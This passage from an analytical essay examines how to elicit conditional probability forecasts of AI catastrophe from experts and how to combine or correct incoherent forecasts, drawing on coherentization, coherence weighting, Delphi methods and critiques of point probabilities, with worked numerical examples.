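Moskowitz and Sarin also argued that researchers need to ask only for first-order conditional probabilities, which condition on a single event, because the answers constrain the probabilities that condition on several. The constraint can be loose for a rare outcome. Suppose outcome U has a 1% chance, events C and D are independent and each 20% likely, and P(U|C) and P(U|D) are both 3%. The probability of U given both C and D could then be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

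With a scenario grid, forecasters judge such combinations directly. In the conditional trees follow-up, each superforecaster gave two numbers for each of 16 scenarios. The researchers gave each forecaster a form containing their earlier answers and presented the scenarios in randomly ordered blocks. In one scenario, experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 and AI kills over a million people by 2050 without an effective response. The group put the chance of this combination at 2.82%, and their combined extinction forecast would rise from 0.94% to 6.21% if it happened.

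Each added condition doubles the number of scenarios to judge, so a fifth would bring it to 32. McCaslin and colleagues gave the grid only to superforecasters because it was so laborious.

Grids may also inflate small probabilities. Under the noise model described earlier, with a misreading rate of 2%, someone's estimates for 16 scenarios would add up to 128% on average. Even after the estimates were scaled down to total 100%, a scenario with a noise-free probability of 0.1% would be at about 1.6%. The form may have counteracted this for P(U), because forecasters could see their earlier number and adjust the grid to reproduce it. Most kept their earlier P(U), but the data don't show whether any of them adjusted the grid to do so.

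Describing the scenarios vividly could also distort experts' judgments. In a laboratory experiment in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people who received information as part of a story strayed further from Bayes' rule after an informative signal than people given an equivalent problem about urns. The story group revised their beliefs about as often, but less accurately.

### Ratios, odds and comparison events

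Researchers can avoid asking for P(U|C) by asking how many times as likely the catastrophe is with the condition as without it. If the answer is r, then

P(U|not-C) = P(U) / (1 + P(C) × (r − 1))

and P(U|C) is r times that. The implied complement can't be negative, whatever the expert answers.

But a format that prevents contradictory answers also hides contradictions in what an expert thinks. The expert who thinks the risk is 20% with a bad result and 2% without it would answer "ten times". Combined with her 5% overall risk and 40% chance of a bad result, that gives a risk of 10.9% with a bad result and 1.1% without it. This is a fourth way to make her answers consistent, and the researchers would have chosen it for her without her or them noticing.

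Ratio judgments don't seem to correct overconfidence. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites earlier evidence in favour of deriving probabilities from ratios, but in its own experiment overconfidence was about the same with ratios as with direct answers.

Other formats aim to help people distinguish between tiny probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks about it. One remedy they suggested in 2023 was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a familiar event, such as being struck by lightning. Pinsent proposed asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then for a narrower answer. This wouldn't require people to know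 how likely the familiar event is, though the range of options might still influence their answers.

The "1 in X" format also makes coherence easier to check. The X for the condition times the X for the catastrophe given the condition must be at least the X for the catastrophe. A skeptic who answers 1 in 100, 1 in 5 and 1 in 1,000, respectively, can see that these are incoherent, because 100 × 5 is less than 1,000.

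Comparison events can themselves anchor estimates. In the survey of the public, the format and examples together lowered estimates by a factor of 600,000. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their estimates were accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities.

### Question order and training

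McCaslin and colleagues randomized the order of questions within each of the two parts of their survey. This prevents fatigue or ideas from earlier questions from always affecting the same questions, but it doesn't make any individual less biased. Everyone still gave P(U) first, so the randomization couldn't reduce anchoring on that answer. The researchers did not report whether order made a difference.

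Training could target specific mistakes, such as confusing P(U|C) with P(C|U). Interviewees in one study needed only about ten minutes to learn how a conditional tree works, but this doesn't guarantee coherent judgments, since even practised forecasters in that study often struggled at first.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that training improves geopolitical forecasts. They argue that no amount of training will produce good forecasts where there is little useful evidence. That is a fair point about accuracy, but people can learn to make their answers consistent without any evidence about AI.

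### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts hold a group discussion between two rounds of private estimates. They typically give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, so that they don't build a narrow range around a number they have already given. Both methods are meant to help experts correct misunderstandings and share evidence without letting the most confident speaker decide the result.

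Discussion does not always bring people closer together. Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the start, although the organizers had expected debate to make their forecasts converge.

Nor does either method check for coherence, and the feedback may even cause incoherence. Here are three invented experts, each of them coherent:

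| | P(U) | P(C) | P(U\|C) | Implied P(U\|not-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Second expert | 2% | 5% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Third expert | 20% | 40% | 30% | 13.3% |
| Median of each column | 2% | 40% | 30% | −16.7% |

The last entry is the value that the three medians imply, not the median of the column. If the organizers report the medians and an expert defers to them, she will adopt an incoherent set of answers. Showing her each colleague's full set of answers would avoid this.

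Barrett and colleagues propose a Delphi method in which language models play all the experts, mainly so that others can reproduce the result. Its performance would not show how Delphi affects human experts. No published study appears to have tested whether experts on AI make more coherent conditional forecasts when they use Delphi or IDEA than when they work alone.

### Evidence since 2024

McCaslin and colleagues' statement that experimental evidence is lacking still broadly holds. The 1983 and 1996 experiments compared ways of asking, but not for forecasts of rare catastrophes. *Fooling Yourself* and the study by Aina and colleagues are only indirectly relevant, because they examine how laboratory subjects update their beliefs.

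*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of different ways of asking more directly, but on language models forecasting stocks. Coherence depended on the details of the prompt even when the events stayed the same. The forecasts were clearly incoherent when each query asked about a single event, and adding information such as headlines sometimes made them less coherent. Averaging several responses helped only modestly. The study doesn't show that people behave similarly, but if they do, researchers should test whether putting both branches on one page helps.

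Accuracy is harder to test because, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains, a conditional forecast can be right or wrong about conditions that nobody will ever observe. If each condition has a 10% chance, researchers can expect to score only one in ten forecasts, so they need many questions that resolve quickly. Baseball games, which the Forecasting Research Institute has used in a conditional trees experiment, would suit such a test, but a method that works for baseball might fail for questions about extinction.

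### The case against point probabilities

Some critics think policymakers should not use these numbers at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: from similar past cases, from a reliable theory or from a good track record. They say that no past event is similar enough to AI extinction, and that we have no theory of technology and governance comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts.

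Track records don't help either, because evaluators can't use them to tell whether someone overestimates rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events differ only slightly. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

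They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They would still use forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on realistic tasks. In effect, this approach keeps estimates of P(C) and drops estimates of P(U) and P(U|C). But someone still has to decide which milestones should worry a government, and that decision is a judgment about P(U|C) even if nobody writes down a number.

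A reader objected in the comments that, given the uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary either. In the essay, they answer this objection by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking for more than a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which he calls *Belief*. A star is possible on four sides in six, all but the two known to be blank, which he calls *Plausibility*. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible sides. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

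For AI risk, Lohn would ask experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't. The two answers can add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is ignorance. Lohn calculates probability from these two answers alone, so an expert who says 25% might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, or 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and ignorant about the rest.

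This may also explain the expert's incoherent answers. Her 5% may have described the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, while her 20% described how likely a catastrophe was after a bad result. Asking her Lohn's two questions could uncover the mix-up, and she would not need to revise her beliefs.

Lohn's approach can give varied and sometimes strange results, which he calls an important shortcoming. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, it is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn also notes that analysts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability, and that all of these numbers "attempt to quantify the unknowable."

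### Comparable numbers for decisions

Lohn still recommends asking for a probability too. Barrett and colleagues point out that expressing confidence as a number would help developers compare safety arguments, see which doubts matter most and decide when they have done enough testing.

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. If it wants to minimize its expected losses, it should pay if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%. If it learns only that Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, it can't tell whether to pay. It also couldn't afford to guard against everything sufficiently plausible, because where ignorance is this great, almost every imaginable catastrophe would qualify.

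If one policy works across the whole range, nobody needs to choose between the repairs. Suppose the regulator in the first example would halt deployment at any risk above 8%. A bad evaluation result would then lead to a halt under all three repairs. With a limit of 15%, the expert would have to say whether she meant 9.5% or 20%.

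## Combining incoherent forecasts from many experts

Combining experts' probabilities in the obvious way can produce an incoherent set even when every expert is coherent. Researchers have two main remedies for incoherence. *Coherentization* replaces an incoherent set of probabilities with the nearest coherent one, and *coherence weighting* gives more weight to experts whose answers are more coherent. Both have improved accuracy on questions with known answers. The case for using them on forecasts of AI catastrophe is much weaker, and a common form of coherence weighting would give skeptics more weight simply because their probabilities are low.

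### How coherent experts form an incoherent group

Take two invented experts, each of them coherent:

| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not-C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Expert B | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Average of each column | 26% | 22.5% | 5.05% | 12.6% |

The average P(U) is 12.6%, but the other three averages combine to

0.26 × 22.5% + 0.74 × 5.05% = 9.6%

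Averaging each column separately loses the three points because it ignores that Expert A thinks the condition is both likely and dangerous, while Expert B thinks it is neither. Real panels have the same pattern. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants gave much higher estimates than the skeptics for both the probability of the evaluation finding and the risk if it occurred.

Averaging joint probabilities avoids the problem. Expert A gives "C and U" 20% and "U without C" 5%, and Expert B gives each about 0.1%. The averages are 10.05% and 2.55%, which add up to 12.6%, the average of the two experts' P(U). The totals always match because the law of total probability, when written with joint probabilities, involves only addition, and the average of several sums equals the sum of the averages. The analyst can then divide the first average by the average P(C), 26%, to get a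 group P(U|C) of 38.7%, and the second by the average P(not-C), 74%, to get a group P(U|not-C) of 3.4%.

That 38.7% is close to Expert A's own answer because dividing in this way weights each expert's P(U|C) by the probability she gave to C, which gives Expert A 96% of the weight. This makes some sense, because if C happened, the expert who gave it 50% would look like a better forecaster than the one who gave it 2%. But someone who is good at predicting evaluation results may know little about what follows from them. The plain average of 22.5% is a fair summary of what the two experts think would follow from C, as long as nobody multiplies it by the average P(C).

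Medians don't have this property, even for joint probabilities. Suppose one expert puts 9% on "C and U" and 1% on "U without C", another reverses those numbers, and a third gives 0.1% to each. The medians are 1% for each part but 10% for U as a whole.

The conditional trees report shows how published averages can be incoherent. Each concerned expert had answered only some of the questions, so McCaslin and colleagues built the experts' diagram by multiplying the whole group's average P(U), 17%, by the average factor by which each condition changed people's forecasts. This method doesn't guarantee coherence, though it can come close. For developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050, the average probability was 54%, and the average factors were 1.4 if the event happened and 0.6 if it didn't. Together these imply a P(U) of 17.5%, close to the original 17%.

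The same method would have failed for the superforecasters. They gave a 6% chance to an AI system killing over a million people by 2050 without an effective response (C), and on average this would multiply their forecasts of U by 23. With their average P(U) of 0.26%, those figures give "C and U" a probability of 0.36%, which is impossible because it is higher than the probability of U alone. The two figures are also different kinds of average, since the 6% is a geometric mean of odds and the 23 is an arithmetic mean.

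### Finding the nearest coherent set

Averaging joint probabilities works only if each expert is coherent and answers every question. In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the *coherent approximation principle*, which requires neither. This method finds the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from the experts' answers (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*).

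Suppose an expert answers 20% for P(C), 30% for P(U|C), 2% for P(U|not-C) and 5% for P(U). The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Convert the conditional answers to joint probabilities. "C and U" is 0.20 × 30% = 6%, and "U without C" is 0.80 × 2% = 1.6%.
2. Compare their sum with P(U). They add up to 7.6%, which is 2.6 points more than 5%.
3. Divide the gap equally among the three numbers, since this makes the sum of squared changes as small as possible. Each moves by 0.87 points, so P(U) rises to 5.87%, "C and U" falls to 5.13% and "U without C" falls to 0.73%.
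4. Convert back. P(U|C) is now 5.13/20, or 25.7%, and P(U|not-C) is 0.73/80, or 0.9%.

P(C) stays at 20% throughout, which is a choice in itself, because her estimate of C may have been the mistake.

Changing probabilities by the same number of percentage points changes the smaller ones proportionally more. P(U) and P(U|C) each changed by about a sixth, while P(U|not-C) fell by more than half. If she had said 0.5% for P(U|not-C) instead of 2%, the method would have reduced it to exactly zero. That would imply that a catastrophe can't happen without C, which is implausible and is also what the simplest repairs to her answers would imply.

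Measuring changes on a logarithmic scale prevents this. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) compares least squares with generalized Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory. If someone's probabilities for a set of exclusive possibilities don't add up to 100%, correcting them with least squares adds the same amount to each, while correcting them with KL divergence multiplies each by the same factor. In the example, using KL divergence raises P(U) by a factor of 1.23 and lowers both joint probabilities by that factor, so the expert still thinks the catastrophe is 15 times as likely with C as without it.

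| Method | P(U) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5% | 30% | 2% |
| Least squares on joint probabilities | 5.9% | 25.7% | 0.9% |
| Least squares on conditional forecasts | 6.5% | 29.7% | 0.8% |
| Equal factors | 6.2% | 24.3% | 1.6% |

All three repairs are coherent, and arithmetic alone can't determine which is closest to what she believes. For a rare catastrophe, adjusting the answers by equal factors seems the most sensible, because an expert who says 0.1% is more likely to be wrong by a factor of two than by two percentage points. However, this method can't change an answer of exactly 0%, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

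### A guaranteed but small improvement

Forecasters often use *proper scoring rules*, under which a person gets the best expected score by reporting her real beliefs. According to *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), under any proper rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent replacement that scores better no matter what happens. For the Brier score, coherentizing by least squares produces such a replacement.

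In the example, the repair lowers the total Brier penalty on the three adjusted numbers by about 0.0002 whether the catastrophe happens with C, without C or not at all. If there is no catastrophe, the penalty falls from 0.0064 to 0.0061. But the guarantee applies only to the total for the three numbers. The repair raised P(U) from 5% to 5.9%, so if no catastrophe happens, her forecast of the catastrophe scores worse than before.

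The method can improve forecasts more when they are more inconsistent. Predd and colleagues tested their version on five sets of forecasts, in which each person judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations, such as one event happening without another. The forecasters were business students predicting stocks, other students predicting economic indicators, basketball fans predicting two games, and Houston homeowners answering questions about local property and pollution. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

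| Forecasts | People | Original | Each person coherentized | Plain group average | Group coherentized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

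Coherentizing each person's answers cut the penalty by 9% to 19%. Coherentizing the whole group's answers together beat the plain average by 3% to 14%. The theorem already guarantees that individual scores will not get worse, so better evidence comes from the gap between the average probability people gave to events that happened and to events that didn't. Coherentizing each person's answers widened this gap in all five sets, from 6.4 to 10.9 percentage points for stocks. But the students and homeowners were poor forecasters. On stocks and property, their original answers scored worse than answering 50% to every question would have, and coherentizing each person's answers separately did not change that.

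### Choices that matter more than the repair

The way an analyst measures distance also determines how he combines several people's forecasts of the same event. Least squares gives the ordinary average. The logarithmic measure that Hess and Levine (2024) study in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* gives the geometric mean of odds, which also produced the lower figure in the dispute over Froolow's chain. For Experts A and B, the ordinary average of P(U) is 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.5%. Both experts were already coherent and needed no correction, so this fivefold difference comes entirely from how the analyst treats their disagreement.

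The result can also depend on whether an analyst averages the experts' forecasts before or after making them coherent. Pettigrew imagines two epidemiologists judging whether the next flu pandemic will come in a particular year. Amira gives 50% to yes and 10% to no, and Benito gives 20% and 60%. If the analyst takes ordinary averages first, each answer gets 35%, and scaling the two to total 100% raises each to 50%. If the analyst scales each person's answers first, Amira's yes becomes 83% and Benito's 25%, and the average is 54%. Pettigrew proves that the order makes no difference if the analyst pairs ordinary averages with least squares, or geometric averages with scaling.

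Missing answers cause a subtler problem. Suppose Expert B gives P(C), P(U|C) and P(U), but nobody asks for P(U|not-C). Her other answers already imply that it is 0.1%, so leaving it out should change nothing. Under the original least-squares method, the group's P(U) rises from 12.6% to 13.2%, because Expert A has now given more answers and so has more influence. In *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), Pettigrew demonstrates the same flaw and finds that dividing each person's influence by the number of answers doesn't fix it. If a survey asks about only one branch but an expert's answers determine the value for the other, analysts can solve the problem by filling in that value before combining the forecasts. Analysts need a further rule for choosing a value when an expert's answers allow a range, as in the conditional trees survey, where experts skipped whole questions.

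### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherentization treats everyone's answers alike. Coherence weighting uses the size of each person's repair as a clue to how much she knows. The analyst measures the distance between her original answers and the coherentized ones, usually written ι (iota), and converts it to a weight. A common formula, which Wang and colleagues used in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, is

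weight = e^(−β × ι)

A perfectly coherent person has a weight of 1. The analyst chooses β, and a higher β makes the weight fall faster as incoherence grows. The method is attractive for AI risk because it needs only a few logically related answers from each person and no record of past accuracy.

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, improved on a plain average by up to 30% by adjusting people's answers to make them coherent and then weighting them. Fifty-eight psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability for "one or the other". Some students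 saw the four statements together, while others saw them separated by statements on all the other topics.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data to isolate the effect of the weights. They coherentized everyone's answers first, then compared weighted with unweighted averages in simulated groups drawn from the students. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. It helped more when the related statements were far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers an hour later without trying, but one who is guessing probably won't.

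Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people solved puzzles about two species of turtle. Participants received some of the probabilities, such as how common each species was and how often it carried a gene, and had to work out the rest. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. Like AI risk questions, these puzzles involve conditional probabilities, but participants had enough information to calculate every correct answer with Bayes' theorem, so anyone who reasoned coherently from it would be right.

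The weights helped less on questions other than those used to calculate them. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answer on one topic by her coherence on the other 59, the gains were small, and almost vanished for students who had seen related statements together. The gains shrank less for the turtle puzzles, where every question required the same skill. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* similarly found that coherentization always helped, but weighting helped less on unrelated questions.

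People can give coherent answers without being accurate. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, so their answers were perfectly consistent but wrong by about 25 points on average. With the strongest coherence weighting, enlarging a simulated group from 25 to 100 people sometimes made it less accurate, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these participants.

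### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Coherence weighting makes sense only if people with more coherent answers tend to be more accurate. The psychologist George Wright and colleagues looked for this link in several studies from 1987 to 1994 and found no consistent correlation. Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small to detect one. They add that errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the measure of coherence but not in the measure of accuracy, which could have hidden a real relationship.

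Newer evidence mostly supports the link between coherence and accuracy. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 100%. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. The scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected. Collins and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which superforecasters were more coherent than other forecasters.

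This is good evidence that people who reason well about probability also tend to forecast well on questions that resolve. It doesn't show that teaching people the rules of probability, or adjusting their answers to follow those rules, would give them the same advantage, because coherent people may also be more careful or better informed.

### Why the gains may not carry over to AI catastrophe

Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why coherence is associated with accuracy, and both are weaker for AI catastrophe. People who know a fact give coherent answers about it, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Coherent reasoning also gives the right answer when the starting information is correct, as in the turtle puzzles, but AI experts have to supply that information themselves. If an expert's P(C) and both of her conditional forecasts are ten times too high, combining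 them correctly won't correct the error.

The usual distance measure also favours small numbers. Take two of the invented experts from earlier, a concerned expert and a skeptic, whose branches combined to more than their unconditional forecasts:

| | Concerned expert | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 25% | 0.1% |
| What the branches combine to | 33.75% | 0.149% |
| Excess as a share of P(U) | 35% | 49% |
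| Least-squares distance, ι | 0.051 | 0.0003 |

The skeptic's inconsistency is larger in proportion, but his distance is less than a hundredth of hers. After coherentization, their plain average P(U) is 14%. With the exponential formula, it falls to 10.6% when β is 10 and to 0.3% when β is 100. Collins and colleagues tested both values of β. When β is 100, the group's forecast is almost entirely the skeptic's, because his low probabilities keep his distance small. Measuring inconsistency by ratios would instead give him slightly less weight than her.

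Coherence weighting would also reward experts who ignore the condition. Repeating P(U) for both branches is coherent, so it gets the full weight of 1, as answering 50% to every turtle question did.

Existing AI panels provide little basis for weighting experts by coherence. The 2023 studies calculated P(U|not-C) instead of asking for it and prompted people to correct impossible answers, so nearly every set of answers they kept is coherent. To weight experts this way, researchers would have to ask for both P(U|C) and P(U|not-C), preferably far apart in the survey, and record the answers before prompting anyone to revise them.

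The Coherence Forecasting Scale avoids some of these problems, because a person's score doesn't depend on how low her AI forecasts are. But nine of the 11 skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters, who would probably score well, so weighting that panel by the scale would probably lower its estimate of the risk. That would be an improvement if the skill that helps superforecasters with short-range questions also helps with AI catastrophe, but a bias if the concerned experts' knowledge of AI matters more. Researchers could test the weights on AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as benchmark results. Success there would only modestly support using the weights to forecast extinction, because the carry-over between topics was weak in the student experiments.
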